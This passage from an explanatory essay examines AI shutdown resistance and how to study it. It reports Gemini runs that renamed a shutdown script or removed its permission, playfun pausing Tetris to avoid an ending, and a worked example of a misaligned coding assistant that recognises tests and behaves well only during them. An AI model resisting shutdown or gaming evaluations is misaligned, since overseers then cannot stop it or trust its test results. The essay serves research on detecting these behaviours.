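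In some runs Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script, and in others it tried to remove the permission that let the script run. This variety suggests something more flexible than one learned habit. A researcher could answer the fifth question properly by locking the script against changes and seeing whether the model then tries another method. Ofria's switch to random inputs came closest to such an experiment, but it tested a population rather than a single system.

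Varying what a prompt says will end, from one session to a permanent wipe, can help answer the first question. But nothing described in the prompt actually happens to the model, and the model may be responding to signs that the scenario is invented. The second question, whether the ending plays any part in choosing the behaviour, is easier to investigate by removing the warning and checking whether the behaviour changes than by trusting what a model writes about its reasons. This question is easier to answer for playfun because anyone can read its scoring rule, while nobody can yet read a language model in the same way.

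A further control would separate the effect of shutdown from that of conflict in general. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the two about as often as it wavers over shutting down, shutdown as such has no special effect.

### What carries over to present models

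The old cases do show that an optimiser may avoid an ending in a way its designer never thought of, as playfun did by pausing Tetris. Anyone who builds a system that gains by avoiding an interruption should expect it to try methods nobody anticipated, whether it searches, learns or evolves.

The other lesson, from Avida, is that a fixed and recognisable test can select for behaviour that appears only under test. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that starts with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall to less than 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned assistant would have only a 0.99^1000 chance of passing them all. But if a misaligned assistant recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, it passes as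 surely as an aligned one, so the odds stay even. Ofria likewise could learn nothing from a passing result about an organism that halted on his fixed inputs.

Disguising the tests would not fully solve the company's problem, just as random inputs did not fully solve Ofria's. An assistant that wrote insecure code once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests without recognising any of them. But selection would favour such behaviour only if it brought some advantage outside the tests, as faster copying did in Avida. A company could create similar conditions if it kept retraining its models until they passed the same tests while the unwanted behaviour still earned reward elsewhere in training.

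The old stories can't tell anyone what motives language models have, or how often such models resist shutdown.

The mechanisms also differ. A language model learns first from an enormous quantity of human writing and then from further training on tasks and instructions, whereas neither playfun nor the Avida organisms learned from text. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the human writing includes the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, which a model could copy. It also includes plenty of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off.
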